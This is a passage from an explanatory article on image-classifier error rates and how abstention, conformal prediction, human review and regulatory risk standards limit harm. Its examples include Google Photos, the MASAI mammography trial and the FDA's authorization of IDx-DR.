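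These cases don't give an error rate without the number of searches behind them, but they do show how much the harm from one false match can vary. Six months in jail takes as much time as about 50,000 five-minute conversations with an officer, even before counting a lost job or home. Much of the blame lies with investigators who treated a match as proof, so a police force can reduce this harm by requiring other evidence before an arrest, without changing the software.

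### The Google Photos label of 2015

Products whose mistakes are usually trivial can also cause severe harm. Google Photos sorted people's private photographs, and a wrong label normally meant a few seconds spent looking for a picture. But in June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label.

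A low average error rate did not excuse this mistake, which repeated an old racist insult against people who had long suffered it. The cost formula can account for such harm if each kind of mistake has its own cost. Suppose 5% of photographs get a wrong label and each mistake does one cent of harm, an average of 0.05 cents per photograph. If one photograph in 10 million also gets a label that does $10,000 of harm, that adds 0.1 cents to the average. The rare mistake then does twice as much harm as all the ordinary ones together but adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the error rate.

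Some people would object to assigning any number to the harm of such an insult and would simply forbid the mistake. Both views support Google's decision to remove the label. This had the same effect as setting the threshold for that class too high for any image to meet. It ended the false positives, but the system then missed every real gorilla. *Wired* reported in January 2018 that searches in the app for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still found nothing.

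Google acted only after a user had been insulted. Developers can look for such mistakes before release by listing the most harmful wrong labels and testing the system on many photographs of the people those labels would hurt. A random sample of 10,000 photographs would almost certainly not include a mistake that occurs once in 10 million.

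## How abstention, human review and second systems reduce error

The error rate users experience can be far below the system's own if something catches its mistakes first. In abstention, a system gives no answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person or another procedure. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. An image may be ambiguous, such as a blurred photo of a dog that could be a husky or a malamute, or it may be novel, such as a photo of a species missing from the training images.

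Confidence scores are better at flagging ambiguous inputs than unfamiliar ones. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, cite evidence that many neural networks almost always assign high confidence to inputs far from anything in their training data. They recommend designing the whole system to handle cases where the classifier gives no answer. A car that can't read a road sign can check its GPS data or alert the driver. An aircraft can't stop in flight the way a train can stop on its track, so its designers need another fallback.

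### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out when a machine should abstain. His 1970 paper, which Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints, dates from a time when the main use was reading printed characters. The rule is to answer only when the expected cost of a mistake is below the cost of referral. If p is the probability that the best guess is right, C the cost of a mistake and r the cost of referring a case, the system should answer when (1 − p) × C < r, or:

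p > 1 − r / C

If a referral costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $10, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $1, the threshold falls to 50%. If a mistake costs less than a referral, the system should never refer.

This version assumes that whoever receives the case is always right. If the reviewer is wrong in a share h of cases, the cost of a referral rises by h × C and the threshold falls to 1 − r / C − h. With a 3% reviewer error, the system in the first example should answer when its confidence is above 92%, rather than 95%.

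Chow proved that no other rule achieves a given error rate with fewer referrals. He also showed that if the probabilities are correct, the error rate can be calculated from them without checking any answers. For example, if a system answers 8,000 images with an average confidence of 97.5%, about 2.5% of those answers, or 200, should be wrong.

Both results need correct probabilities, though the rule tolerates some error in them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a mistake is five times as bad as a referral, the decision depends only on whether the probability is above 80%, so it is the same at 88% as at 96%. Errors near the threshold, however, can change the decision. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimates are wrong, and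 setting a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off.

### How much error referral removes

Suppose a system misclassifies 800 of 10,000 images, an error rate of 8%, and is then set to refer the 20% with the lowest confidence scores. If those 2,000 images include three quarters of the mistakes, 200 mistakes remain among the 8,000 images the system answers, an error rate of 2.5%. Its coverage, the share of images it answers itself, is 80%.

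In Zoppi and colleagues' terms, misclassifications have dropped by 75%, but only 30% of the withheld answers were wrong. The other 1,400 were correct, so referring them took a reviewer's time without preventing any errors. If the confidence scores were unrelated to accuracy, the referred images would contain only 20% of the mistakes, and the error rate on the rest would still be 8%.

The referred images still need answers, and they are harder than average:

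| Reviewers' error on the 2,000 referred images | Mistakes among all 10,000 | Error reaching the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 3% | 260 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 400 | 4.0% |
| 30% | 800 | 8.0% |

In the last row, the reviewers do no better than the system would have done on the same images, so referring them does not reduce the overall error. A supplier who quotes only the 2.5% error rate leaves out the hardest fifth of the images, which were sent to reviewers.

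Abstention produced strong results on ImageNet-1k years ago. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the network's highest class score as its confidence. Their procedure takes about 25,000 labelled images, sorts them by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold at which the error on the answered images stays under a chosen limit. It allows for sampling error, so the true error exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 0.1%. They then checked the thresholds on another 25,000 images. These are the results for ResNet-50:

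| Measure | Error limit | Error on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |
| Top-5 | 5% | 4.6% | 88% |
| Top-1 | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| Top-1 | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| Top-1 | 20% | 19.6% | 87% |

A classifier could thus reach a top-1 error of 5% in 2017, but only by answering for just the easier half of the photographs. A 2026 classifier could reach 5% while answering for many more of them, because its error is about 9% when it never abstains. However, wrong labels limit how far the measured error can fall.

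The error rate also depends on how confidence is measured. When the system answered only for the 60% of images with the highest confidence, using the highest class score as the measure gave a top-1 error of 10%. A more complex method, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, gave more than 20%.

The guarantee holds only if the images in use come from the same source as the labelled ones. It covers only the average error rate over all answered images, not the rate for each class.

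### Conformal prediction

A system can also respond to doubt by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many, so that the right class is among them at a chosen rate. A common version, for a target of 90%, works like this:

1. Collect labelled images that the system has not trained on, for example 999.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the system's confidence in the correct class, so that a high score means the system did badly.
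3. Sort the scores and take the 900th lowest as the cutoff. In general, for n images and a permitted miss rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, list every class whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the list contains every class with a confidence of at least 15%. A photograph with a confidence of 55% for husky, 30% for malamute and 10% for wolf gets the list "husky, malamute", while a clear picture of a school bus gets one name. A company could accept lists with one name and send longer or empty lists to a person.

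The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds for any classifier, though a bad one will produce long lists. Papers on the method call the share of lists that contain the right class "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is clearer because "coverage" can also mean the share of cases a system answers.

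The 90% guarantee applies to all the lists taken together, so the error rate can be higher among the lists with only one name, which are the ones a company would accept. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get a single name, and 100 of the 1,000 lists miss the right class, as the 90% target allows. If all 100 misses are among the single names, 17% of those names are wrong.

The guarantee also does not apply to each group of images separately. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a system can include the right class for 90% of images overall by succeeding on every familiar kind of image and failing on all the rest. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee failed when the same test images appeared in different class proportions, as they would if a clinic began to see more of one disease.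 A clinic that knows the new proportions can reweight its labelled images to match.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) created 100 test environments by mixing images from 26 sources in different proportions. With a target of 95%, the standard method fell short in many of them. An adaptive method met the target in most, without being told which source an image came from. Even without a shift, the inclusion rate in a deployment can fall below the target by chance, according to *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026). With only 100 labelled images, a shortfall of three percentage points would not be unusual.

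### Whether current models' confidence can be trusted

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the deep networks of the time were often overconfident. They removed much of this overconfidence by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using labelled images, before converting the scores to probabilities. Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google found in 2021 that some newer designs, including Vision Transformers, were better calibrated even without this correction.

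Referring the least certain 20% of images requires only that the scores rank images roughly correctly. Chow's rule also requires the probabilities to be roughly accurate near the threshold. If a system is right on only 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the error rate for those answers is 20%, twice the 10% used in applying the rule.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested how well conformal prediction works for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three models that match pictures to class names. They set the cutoffs on 25,000 ImageNet-1k photographs with a target coverage of 90%, then applied them to other collections, including ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each class.

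On the drawings, all three models' lists included the right class about 86% of the time on average. But for 10% to 12% of the classes the rate was below 70%, and almost no class would fall that low by chance. For the worst classes it was zero. The lists nearly always included the right class when the model's best guess was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong, which is when users most need the list.

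A user could not have identified the bad classes in advance. For CLIP, the correlation between a class's inclusion rate on drawings and its accuracy on the original photographs was only 0.14. Raising the target to 99.9% increased the inclusion rate of CLIP's worst class to only 31%, and the average list grew to 453 of the 1,000 names. The only remedy that helped much was to collect labelled drawings of every class and set a cutoff for each, which raised the worst class's rate to about 75%.

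Drawings are a severe test for a model whose cutoff was set on photographs, and few companies will face such a large change. Average inclusion rates were 87% to 89% on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt photograph set. On ImageNet-A, which consists of real photographs that an older classifier got wrong, they ranged from 65% for OpenCLIP to 82% for CLIP. A confidence threshold is therefore usable after a small change in the images, but a company should check it on its own labelled images, separately for each class that matters.

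Multimodal language models that reply in words are harder to check, because a stated "95% sure" is just more text. It can be tested the same way, by grouping the answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

### Why a second model helps less than expected

Two systems that each have a 5% error and fail independently are both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images. If half of each system's mistakes are shared, both are wrong on 2.5%. For a yes-or-no question on 10,000 images, where two wrong answers always agree:

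| | Independent mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
| Systems disagree | 950 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 250 |

If a person settles every disagreement correctly, the second system cuts the error to a twentieth in one case but only to half in the other. Shared mistakes also make the two systems disagree less often, which leaves the reviewer fewer cases and makes the pair look better than it is, so a low rate of disagreement is not evidence of a low error rate.

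Real models share many mistakes. Horia Mania and colleagues, cited by Vasudevan and colleagues, found that ImageNet models agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, and that a better model's mistakes are typically a subset of a weaker one's. In the review of ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes on 20,000 images, so the two shared about 170. They would have shared about six if their mistakes were independent.

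Larger groups of classifiers also share errors. In Guo's 2026 study, all 66 classifiers failed on the same 1.7% of correctly labelled images, which would practically never happen if they failed independently. Agreement between models of different kinds doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed on a wrong answer for 4.7% of ImageNet-1k photographs.

Two models can make the same mistakes because some images are hard and because models trained on the same photographs learn the same wrong labels. Vasudevan and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on larger and more varied data made more diverse mistakes and formed better ensembles. A different sensor, such as a scale beside a camera, should help more than a second network given the same picture. A person's mistakes are not fully independent of a model's either, since Karpathy and GoogLeNet shared more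 mistakes than chance would have produced.

### Wildlife camera traps

Camera traps photograph whatever moves in front of them, and ecologists can collect millions of pictures. Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 3.2 million photographs from the Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania, in which volunteers had labelled 48 species. About three quarters of the pictures showed no animal. One stage of the system separated out the empty pictures, and another named the species in the rest.

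The networks named the species correctly in about 94% of the photographs with animals. The volunteers' combined answers were right 96.6% of the time, judged against experts' answers. By abstaining when its confidence was low, the system matched the volunteers' accuracy while still handling 99.3% of the photographs. The team estimated that this would save more than eight years of full-time work. The 99.3% includes empty pictures. If all the withheld photographs showed animals, the system withheld about 2.8% of the photographs with animals.

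An error of 3.4% can be acceptable here because ecologists mostly use totals, and because the volunteers made about as many mistakes. It would be much less acceptable for a rare species, since a few misidentified antelopes could outnumber the real sightings. The test photographs also came from the same project as the training photographs. In 2018, Sara Beery and colleagues found that error on a different collection roughly doubled for cameras in places the training images didn't cover.

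SpeciesNet, which Google released for general use in 2025, was trained on more than 65 million photographs and has over 2,000 labels. When it cannot determine the species, it can abstain partially by giving a broader group, such as the genus or family, or just "animal". By Google's figures, it names a species for 83% of photographs that show an animal, and 94.5% of those names are right. About 4.6% of animal photographs therefore get a wrong species, and 17% get a less specific answer. A less specific answer can still be more useful to an ecologist than none, since a count of deer may need only "deer family".

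### The MASAI mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to the usual reading or to reading with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used the software Transpara to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, from 8 upwards, marks on suspicious areas. The software never cleared a woman or recalled her for more tests by itself.

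An early analysis of 39,996 women in the AI group shows how well the score concentrated the cancers:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software gave no score for the remaining 306 examinations, which went through standard reading. The 7% of examinations with the highest scores contained 85% of the cancers found. The number of cancers that both the software and the single radiologist missed could be known only later, from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one.

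The next table combines the full results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

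| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. Lund University also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so.

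The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Even allowing for sampling error, most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would hurt patients without benefit. The extra cancers included 23 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and carry the greatest risk of needless treatment. However, about half of these were high-grade and there was no increase in the lowest grade, so it is less likely that all of them were harmless.

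The trial is much stronger evidence than a test on stored pictures because it measured what happened to women under the whole procedure. But the readings took place at one centre, with one make of machine, one version of the software and mostly experienced radiologists. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a new English programme will include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

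Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used software as the second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval from no difference to 9% more). The software alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists (interval from 7% fewer to 4% more). A second system can therefore replace a second person in this task, even though it works from the same images.

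### Automation bias

Human review removes a mistake only if the reviewer notices it. Experiments have found large effects from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard risk categories and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. For 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set, the researchers deliberately suggested the wrong category.

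| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. In the study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a good system would produce. That could have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual, so the effect may be larger in practice.

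A missing warning can also mislead people. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied cancers that detection software had failed to mark. Readers who used the software recognized about 21% of them, compared with about 46% for readers who worked without it. These cases were unusually difficult, and bad advice has a smaller effect on average. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled several studies of medical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

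Reviewers of face recognition results have a different difficulty, because the software picks out people who look alike. David White and colleagues (2015) showed participants a photograph with eight candidates that software had picked from a passport database. Students were wrong about half the time, and so were passport officers who used such software at work. Specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Requiring a person to check every match is therefore weak protection unless somebody has measured how well that person checks.

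Referral can lose much of its benefit if reviewers are biased toward accepting the system's answers. In the earlier example, 600 of the 2,000 referred images had wrong answers. If reviewers see the system's answers and accept half of the wrong ones, 300 mistakes remain. With the 200 mistakes among the other images, the overall error rate is 5%, instead of the 2% it would be if reviewers corrected every wrong answer they saw.

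The MASAI team deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores. Lång and colleagues expected low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. They saw no sign of harmful bias, because the false positive rate didn't rise. That is weak evidence about low scores, which could lead radiologists to miss cancers, but the later count of interval cancers is more reassuring. The team also warned that radiologists may rely too much on the software once they regard it as safe.

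One precaution is to have reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who then agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. The precaution therefore leads reviewers to reject some good advice, and it also makes review slower. A company can find out whether it needs the precaution by slipping cases the machine is known to have gotten wrong into the review queue and counting how many of the wrong answers reviewers accept.

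## What level of error regulators and safety engineers accept

Even with careful review, some errors will reach the people a system serves. Safety engineers decide whether that is acceptable by judging the risk rather than the error rate. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe if its risk is below the tolerable level, which is the level society accepts in a particular context. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore differ in whether they are safe. The tolerable level also changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted a much higher risk in flying than passengers accept today.

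### Four principles for accepting a risk

Suppose a warehouse installs a camera that stops a forklift when a person steps in front of it. Each worker's annual risk of dying in a forklift accident falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, but the camera still misses some people. Regulators and courts have used several principles to decide whether a risk like this is low enough.

One rule is that a new system must be no worse than what it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". In 2017, a German government commission applied a similar rule to automated cars, saying that authorities should license them only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The camera passes because it halves the risk. But if the old system was dangerous, the standard is easy to meet, and a company can do so while leaving out a cheap improvement.

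British law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The rule goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a second sensor halved the forklift risk again for the company's 1,000 workers, it would prevent 1,000 × (1/40,000 − 1/80,000) = 0.0125 deaths a year, worth £25,000 if the company values preventing a death at £2 million. At £50,000 a year, the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. But the law doesn't define "gross", so a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough.

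A fixed numerical limit is easier to check. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and applies ALARP to risks in between, including the forklift camera's. The agency developed these limits for nuclear power stations in the 1980s, and Baruch Fischhoff, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, lists similar proposals for radioactive waste and carcinogens. Someone still has to choose the limit, and Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a threshold that society as a whole accepts.

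In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed judging what risk is acceptable by the risks people already accept. He assumed that trial and error had led society to a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. He estimated from accident statistics that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. By this principle, the warehouse should compare the camera's remaining risk with other risks its workers didn't choose.

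Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected in 1978 that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. They surveyed 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought most of the risks were too high. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of the group's later work, also gives a reason to doubt that people demand stricter standards because a risk is involuntary. Many involuntary risks are also frightening or could kill many people at once, which may matter more. Surveys are limited too, because people can say a risk should be lower without having to give anything up. Past behaviour is therefore a useful comparison but weak evidence that a risk is acceptable.

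### An eye-screening device that misses one case in eight

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the device either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

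Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, which three experienced readers graded without knowing the device's answers. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from the manufacturer until the end. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had complete results:

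| | Device refers the patient | Device passes the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The device missed 12.6% of the cases and wrongly referred 10.5% of the other patients, so its overall error rate was 11%. Partway through the trial, the team began recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. After adjusting for this, the team reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

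The team had discussed limits of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA beforehand, and both results were higher. But the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial is good evidence that the device finds at least four cases in five, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is above 85%. The limits also partly reflected how many patients the team expected to enrol, not only how many missed cases patients could tolerate.

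### Why the FDA accepted these errors

*IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives the agency's reasons for accepting the device's errors. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can find a case that the device missed. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist for other conditions, and the specialist will find some of the missed cases. A false alarm only leads to an eye examination, which doctors recommend every year anyway. The specialist then decides whether the patient needs treatment.

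Most of the missed cases were also less advanced. The device detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It detected 47 of 51 when the team also counted people with swelling visible only on a more sensitive scan.

Without the device, many patients would have had no examination. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* quotes an FDA official, Malvina Eydelman, saying that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. Those who do may not get a more accurate result than the device gives. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The comparison is rough because these studies involved different patients, but the device does well on the principle that a system must be no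 worse than what it replaces.

Repeat screening is a limited safeguard against missed cases. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people 10 times each, and the device gave the same result every time for 23 of them. A second test soon after a missed case will therefore probably miss it again, and a test a year later helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see. The patient must also come back, yet the case for the device rests partly on the fact that half of patients skip their examinations. The manufacturer could plausibly argue that a test at the family doctor's office is easier to attend, but the main trial screened each patient only once, so it couldn't test whether patients would return.

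The trial also shows why the limits should apply to results from the place of use. An almost identical version of the device had a sensitivity of 97% on stored photographs, about 10 points higher than in the clinics. Some pictures were unusable, as in the Thai clinics that used Google's system. The device gave no result for 33 of the 852 people with a reference grading, and 10 of them had the disease. Its instructions therefore tell doctors to retest or refer such patients instead of treating them as healthy.

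### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation sets a different limit for each kind of failure. Under the usual scale for large aircraft, the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be:

| Effect of the failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
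| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure is based on past accident rates. European and US guidance explains that large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each. The limit is therefore less exact than it looks, because it depends on past performance and a round guess at the number of possible failures.

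Aviation nevertheless has an excellent safety record. The National Academies cite a 2022 fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

The National Academies committee describes an ImageNet error of 5% as excellent for image recognition, but safety-critical software standards support failure rates below 1 in a billion, a difference of a factor of 50 million. The committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Learning methods reduce the average error, often by doing better on common situations while doing worse on rare ones, which cause many accidents. The committee concludes that learned components don't yet meet safety-critical standards. It recommends a separate accuracy target for each situation a system may face, with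 lower error rates where mistakes do more harm.

However, the factor of 50 million compares a share of images with a rate of dangerous failures over time. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 mistakes an hour. Most of these do no harm if the system identifies the next image correctly before the aircraft or car reacts. The danger comes from errors that persist or trigger an immediate action. Designers can reduce it by adding a different sensor, such as radar, or by having a vehicle slow down when it can't identify an object ahead. Showing that the whole system reaches 1 in a billion would still take far more than an ordinary accuracy test.

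### Turning a safety target into an error rate per image

Engineers can work backwards from a safety target to the error they can allow on each image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a camera that watches for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if it gets too close. The pilots also look for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The calculation has four steps:

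1. Set a limit for the whole warning function, here 1 failure in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Divide that limit among the parts that could cause a failure. The sign detector may fail in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
3. Decide how to combine the images. The camera has time for 12 images of a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the software detects it in at least six of them.
4. Find the miss rate per image at which seven or more of the 12 images fail no more often than the target allows.

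If the images fail independently and each has a miss rate of p, the chance of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k) for k from 7 to 12. Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The results are:

| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign | Meets the target of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million | yes |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | yes |
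| 12.4% | about 1 in 5,000 | at the limit |
| 20% | 1 in 260 | no |

Pai sets an error limit of 10% per image, which leaves some margin. An error rate that would be alarming for a single decision can thus be acceptable in an aircraft when the system combines several images and a pilot provides the main protection.

The result depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign aren't. With a miss rate of 2% per image, the formula gives less than one missed sign in a billion, so a fairly ordinary detector would seem to close the gap described by the National Academies. But if one sign in 100 is so dirty that the software misses it in every image, the system will miss at least 1% of signs. That is 50 times the target, although the average miss rate per image could still be well below 10%.

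Pai defends the assumption as a way to set the requirement, and says that engineers must test the finished system against it with realistic, related images. The testing is the important part, because a detector can meet the 10% requirement and still fail the safety target. Engineers therefore need to count missed signs as well as missed images. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could distract the crew or lead them to ignore the warning.

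### What the law requires

The FDA's rules for retinal devices such as IDx-DR require manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, report both with confidence intervals, train operators, and specify in advance which software changes could significantly affect safety. The rules set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the minimums can differ between devices for the same disease. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists minimums of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity for a device that the FDA cleared in 2022. These allowed more missed cases but fewer false alarms than the minimums for IDx-DR. In its trial, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%.

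The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no numerical limit either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The supplier must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. A camera that sorts spare parts usually isn't high-risk. For face identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

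The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing, were late. Once the EU has officially published a standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

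The lack of a legal minimum figure is reasonable, because a single one would make little sense for both a parking barrier and a cancer test. But the word "appropriate" leaves the first judgement to the supplier, who gains from selling the system. A published accuracy figure helps a buyer only if the supplier also describes the images, the operating point and the share of cases the system couldn't answer.

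The National Academies argue that current government measures are too weak for safety-critical systems. Their committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It also proposes review boards like those that approve research on human subjects. Such checks could delay a system that would save lives, and the committee accepts that setting the limit on risk too low can hold back useful inventions. A small supervised trial before general release is a sensible compromise because it limits the number of people exposed while evidence of safety is limited.

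### Whether reducing total harm is enough

Supporters of a new system often argue that it is acceptable because it causes less harm in total than current practice. This argument corrects a real bias. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) contends that society gives too much weight to rare but conspicuous risks, and to harm caused by action rather than inaction. A patient who loses their sight after a machine clears them is probably more likely to make the news than one who loses it because nobody offered a test.

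IDx-DR shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, half of all patients see an eye doctor, and the doctors find 73% of cases, the best of the three figures given earlier. They find about 37 cases. If all 1,000 use the device instead, it finds about 87. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) responds to some critics' rejection of the whole method by arguing that the fault lies with people who use it in biased ways. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the total is all that matters.

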